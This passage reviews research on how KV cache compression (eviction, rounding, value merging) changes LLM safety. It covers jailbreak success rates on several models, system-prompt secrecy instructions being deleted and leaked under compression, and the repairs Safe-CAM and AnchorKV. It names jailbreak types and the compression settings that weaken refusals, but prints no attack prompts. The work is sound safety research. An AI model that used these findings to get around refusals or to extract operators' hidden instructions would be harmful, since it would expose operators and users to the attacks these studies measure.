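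Keeping 20 per cent of the entries at 16 bits uses as much memory as storing all of them at 3.2 bits. Keeping half uses as much memory as an 8-bit cache, and keeping a quarter as much as a 4-bit one, if we ignore scale factors.

Methods differ in which tokens they keep. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, regardless of content. H2O keeps those that have received the most attention so far. SnapKV selects tokens separately for each attention head, based on the attention they receive from the last part of the prompt. PyramidKV keeps fewer tokens in higher layers, and ChunkKV keeps runs of neighbouring tokens together.

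This choice can matter more than the budget. *Semantic Integrity Matters* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested the five methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with jailbreak prompts. The table gives the safety scores in per cent; the score without eviction was 89.0.

| Cache kept | StreamingLLM | H2O | SnapKV | PyramidKV | ChunkKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.5 | 87.5 | 88.9 | 88.8 | 88.9 |
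| 20% | 65.0 | 71.8 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 89.0 |
| 10% | 53.1 | 65.4 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 88.0 |

The paper calls its measure "attack success rate" but interprets a lower score as a loss of safety, so the score is probably the share of attacks that failed. If it is instead the share that succeeded, lower scores in the table mean better safety.

On the more likely reading, StreamingLLM with a 20 per cent budget lowered the model's safety by 24 points and its accuracy on school mathematics by 16 points. SnapKV lowered safety by only 1 point but accuracy by 11, so safety was not always the first ability to decline. Liu and colleagues suggest that eviction may delete safety-critical words from the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions at the start of every conversation.

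### When one instruction disappears

*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how compression affects system prompts in Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each system prompt began with an instruction not to reveal its contents, followed by task instructions. The researchers compressed only the system prompt's cache entries, then asked the model to reveal the prompt, without using a jailbreak.

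As the group deleted more entries, the models increasingly repeated the text they were supposed to keep secret, but still followed the task instructions well. Most of the five eviction methods deleted more of the secrecy instruction than of the task instructions. At very high compression, leakage fell again because the models had also lost the secret text. Putting the secrecy instruction last reduced leakage but made the models worse at the task. The group also reduced leakage by protecting chosen keywords from deletion and by deleting a similar share of each instruction.

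Rounding can't easily produce this pattern because it leaves some trace of every token. The test measured secrecy, not refusal, but an operator's safety rule in a system prompt could disappear in the same way. Refusals learned in training are less exposed because they depend on the weights, not on a written rule in the cache. However, enough of the request must remain in the cache for the model to recognize it as harmful.

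### Jailbreaks against a compressed cache

*When Efficiency Meets Safety* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of cache compression on four 7B chat models: Llama-2, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5. SnapKV evicts tokens, and KVQuant rounds the cache to 8 or 4 bits. CAM also deletes tokens but first merges their values into those of tokens it keeps.

The group used 50 harmful AdvBench requests, each combined with a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks added text found by automatic optimization, some rewrote the request as part of a scenario, some encoded it, and some put examples of compliance before it. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack. Every request included a jailbreak, so the tests don't measure how often the model refuses harmful requests made directly.

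The table shows attack success in per cent for the rewritten requests. The numbers after SnapKV and CAM are the budgets in tokens.

| Cache | Llama-2 | Vicuna | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 27 | 82 | 90 | 78 |
| SnapKV, 32 | 0 | 32 | 30 | 24 |
| SnapKV, 128 | 6 | 86 | 84 | 82 |
| SnapKV, 512 | 22 | 82 | 90 | 68 |
| KVQuant, 8 bits | 14 | 68 | 90 | 76 |
| KVQuant, 4 bits | 18 | 78 | 88 | 0 |
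| CAM, 32 | 2 | 20 | 30 | 8 |
| CAM, 512 | 18 | 78 | 84 | 78 |

With 50 requests, each answer changes the rate by two percentage points, so Llama-2's 27 per cent can't be exactly right, but the large falls are still clear. On the optimized prompts, SnapKV with 32 tokens also cut Llama-2's rate from 54 to 16 per cent, though Vicuna's fell only from 86 to 76.

Ma and colleagues call this accidental robustness and give two explanations. First, these jailbreaks work partly by drawing the model's attention away from the harmful request. SnapKV then scores the request as unimportant and deletes it, so the model can't answer it. Second, the optimized text was tuned on the model with a full cache, and compression changes how the model responds to it. Tuning the text on the compressed model might make the jailbreaks succeed more often, but the group didn't test this.

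Neither explanation means that eviction makes a model more likely to refuse. A model that has lost the request can't give a complete harmful answer, but it would fail at a harmless task in the same way. In the group's plots of internal activations, SnapKV moved harmful requests closer to harmless ones, which should make refusal less likely, but in their worked example the model with SnapKV did refuse. The attack success rate doesn't distinguish refusals from answers that miss the point.

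### Merged values

The other part of the group's finding comes from the jailbreak that puts examples of compliance before the request. For SnapKV and CAM, the table gives the range over six cache budgets from 128 to 1,024 tokens.

| Cache | Llama-2 | Vicuna | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 50 | 80 | 0 |
| SnapKV | 0 | 50 | 84–88 | 2–4 |
| KVQuant, 8 and 4 bits | 0 | 50 | 84–86 | 2 |
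| CAM | 20–34 | 52–74 | 80–88 | 2–4 |

CAM weakened the safety of Llama-2 and Vicuna, while eviction and rounding changed no model's results by more than four answers out of 50. Safety may have stayed stable under SnapKV partly because SnapKV normally deletes entries after the model has read the whole prompt. The first token of the answer, where a refusal often begins, therefore still comes from the full context.

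Attack success rose to 6 per cent when CAM merged entries in Llama-2's first layer alone, and to 34 per cent when it merged them in the first two layers. The group argues that CAM merges the values of many tokens into a few, and that later layers amplify the distortion. Harmful requests also lost their alignment with the refusal direction under CAM.

But CAM damaged much more than Llama-2's refusals. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, the model's score fell from 20.18 to 0.88 on questions about scientific papers and from 31.25 to 2.00 on another question-answering test. The Vicuna results are better evidence for a selective loss of safety, because at the same budget the success rate of attacks rose from 50 to 70 per cent while the score on the scientific-paper questions fell only from 25.61 to 23.80.

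The group's repair, Safe-CAM, makes an attention head less likely to merge a token if it has already merged many:

merge probability = original probability / (1 + 0.1 × earlier merges)

After ten merges, the probability is half the original. This repair brought Llama-2's attack success back to 0 per cent and its score on the scientific papers back to 18.92. Since it restored both, it doesn't show that the merged values had damaged safety in particular.

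### AnchorKV

Ni and Lao (2026) found in *AnchorKV* that eviction made jailbreaks more successful. They used FastKV, which processes every token in the early layers but only a selection in the later ones. Its deletions therefore affect even the first token of the answer, unlike SnapKV's.

Jailbreaks written by another language model succeeded more often against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when FastKV kept 25 per cent of the tokens. Averaged over ten random seeds, attack success rose from 44.0 to 50.6 per cent when the attacking model was also Llama, and from 29.9 to 63.2 per cent when it was Mistral-NeMo.

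Ni and Lao suggest that FastKV deletes the harmful request, so the later layers lack the evidence they need to refuse. Ma and colleagues use the same deletion to explain why jailbreaks fail. Differences in scoring could account for much of the disagreement. Ni and Lao count an attack as successful if the answer contains no refusal phrase, even if the model has lost the request and answers vaguely. Ma and colleagues would count that attack as a failure because they require a full harmful answer. They rejected phrase matching as their main measure because it gave many false positives with compressed caches.

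AnchorKV changes how FastKV selects tokens. It first computes an anchor in layer 15, the mean key for harmful prompts minus the mean key for harmless ones, much as Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction. The anchor separated 104 new harmful prompts from 104 harmless rewordings almost perfectly. The method then lowers the score of each token whose key points along the anchor:

new score = a − λ · ā · h

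Here a is the token's attention score, ā is the average score, h measures how far the token's key lies on the harmful side of a threshold (zero if it doesn't), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. AnchorKV therefore makes harmful-looking tokens more likely to be deleted. Ni and Lao's explanation seems to imply that the content that triggers refusal should be protected, which AnchorKV doesn't do.

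The results come from one random seed. The last column is the average score on LongBench, a set of 16 long-text tasks. The full cache scored 49.23.

| λ | Attack success (%) | LongBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (FastKV) | 68 | 47.64 |
| 1 | 15 | 47.48 |
| 10 | 13 | 46.57 |
| 100 | 55 | 44.81 |
| 300 | 78 | 43.68 |

A moderate penalty cut attack success by about four fifths and lowered the LongBench score by one point. At λ = 300, attack success was higher than with no penalty. Ni and Lao attribute this to the model losing so much of the prompt that it falls back on formulaic text.

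By default, AnchorKV exempts the 30 per cent of tokens with the highest attention scores from the penalty. If FastKV keeps only 25 per cent, all the tokens it would keep are exempt, and penalizing lower-scoring tokens can't move them ahead, so the selection would be the same at every λ. Since the measured results do change with λ, the experiments must have used a larger budget or a smaller exemption, or the code must differ from the paper's description.

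The phrase matching is another weakness, and all the AnchorKV results are for one model. LongBench also doesn't measure whether the model has begun to refuse harmless requests.

### Eviction and rounding at equal memory

Ma and colleagues' tests with encoded requests allow a comparison at similar memory savings. Of the budgets they tested, 30 per cent is the closest to a 4-bit cache, though it saves slightly less memory. The table gives the average attack success rate (in per cent) over four encodings, calculated from the published rates.

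| Model | Full cache | 8 bits | 50% of tokens | 4 bits | 30% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 19.0 | 18.5 | 21.0 |
| Vicuna | 58.0 | 54.5 | 41.0 | 57.0 | 19.0 |
| Mistral | 40.5 | 39.5 | 27.5 | 36.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 50.0 | 52.5 | 41.5 | 4.5 | 25.5 |

Rounding to 8 bits changed little, while deleting half the tokens from the cache lowered attack success in three of the models. The drop probably reflects poorer comprehension more than better safety, because a model needs nearly every symbol to decode a message, and deleting some of them makes the request unreadable. Llama-2's attack success rate rose from 17.0 to 21.0 per cent, but this could be chance, since each figure is based on 200 answers and the standard error of the difference is about four percentage points.

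Qwen's 4.5 per cent result with a 4-bit cache probably reflects broken text, as in Xu and colleagues' tests of the same model, rather than the near-perfect resilience that Ma and colleagues describe. KVQuant gives each key channel its own scale, which should have handled Qwen's key bias, so the version Ma and colleagues tested may have used coarser scales.

SnapKV and an 8-bit cache can save the same amount of memory on the prompt, but not on the answer. If SnapKV deletes half the cache entries for a 100-token prompt and the model writes a 300-token answer, the whole cache shrinks by 12.5 per cent. An 8-bit cache shrinks by half, because the software rounds the answer's entries too.

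The cache is like a table with a row for each token and a column for each channel. Eviction deletes rows, so its effect on refusal depends on which tokens matter. Rounding changes every row but damages some columns more than others, which makes its effect depend on which channels matter. The outlier channels are largely fixed, so an operator can learn a good deal about a rounding format from a fixed set of harmful requests. The important tokens change with every prompt, so a test of eviction has to vary the system prompt, the position of the request and the length of the context. Length matters because a budget of 512 tokens keeps 85 per cent of a 600-token prompt but only 5 per cent of a 10,000-token one.

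Operators can also delete some cache entries and round the rest. In *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference* (2025), keeping 40 per cent of the entries and rounding them to 4 bits reduced the cache to a tenth of its size. The average task score fell only from 49.21 to 48.55, but the test didn't measure refusal.
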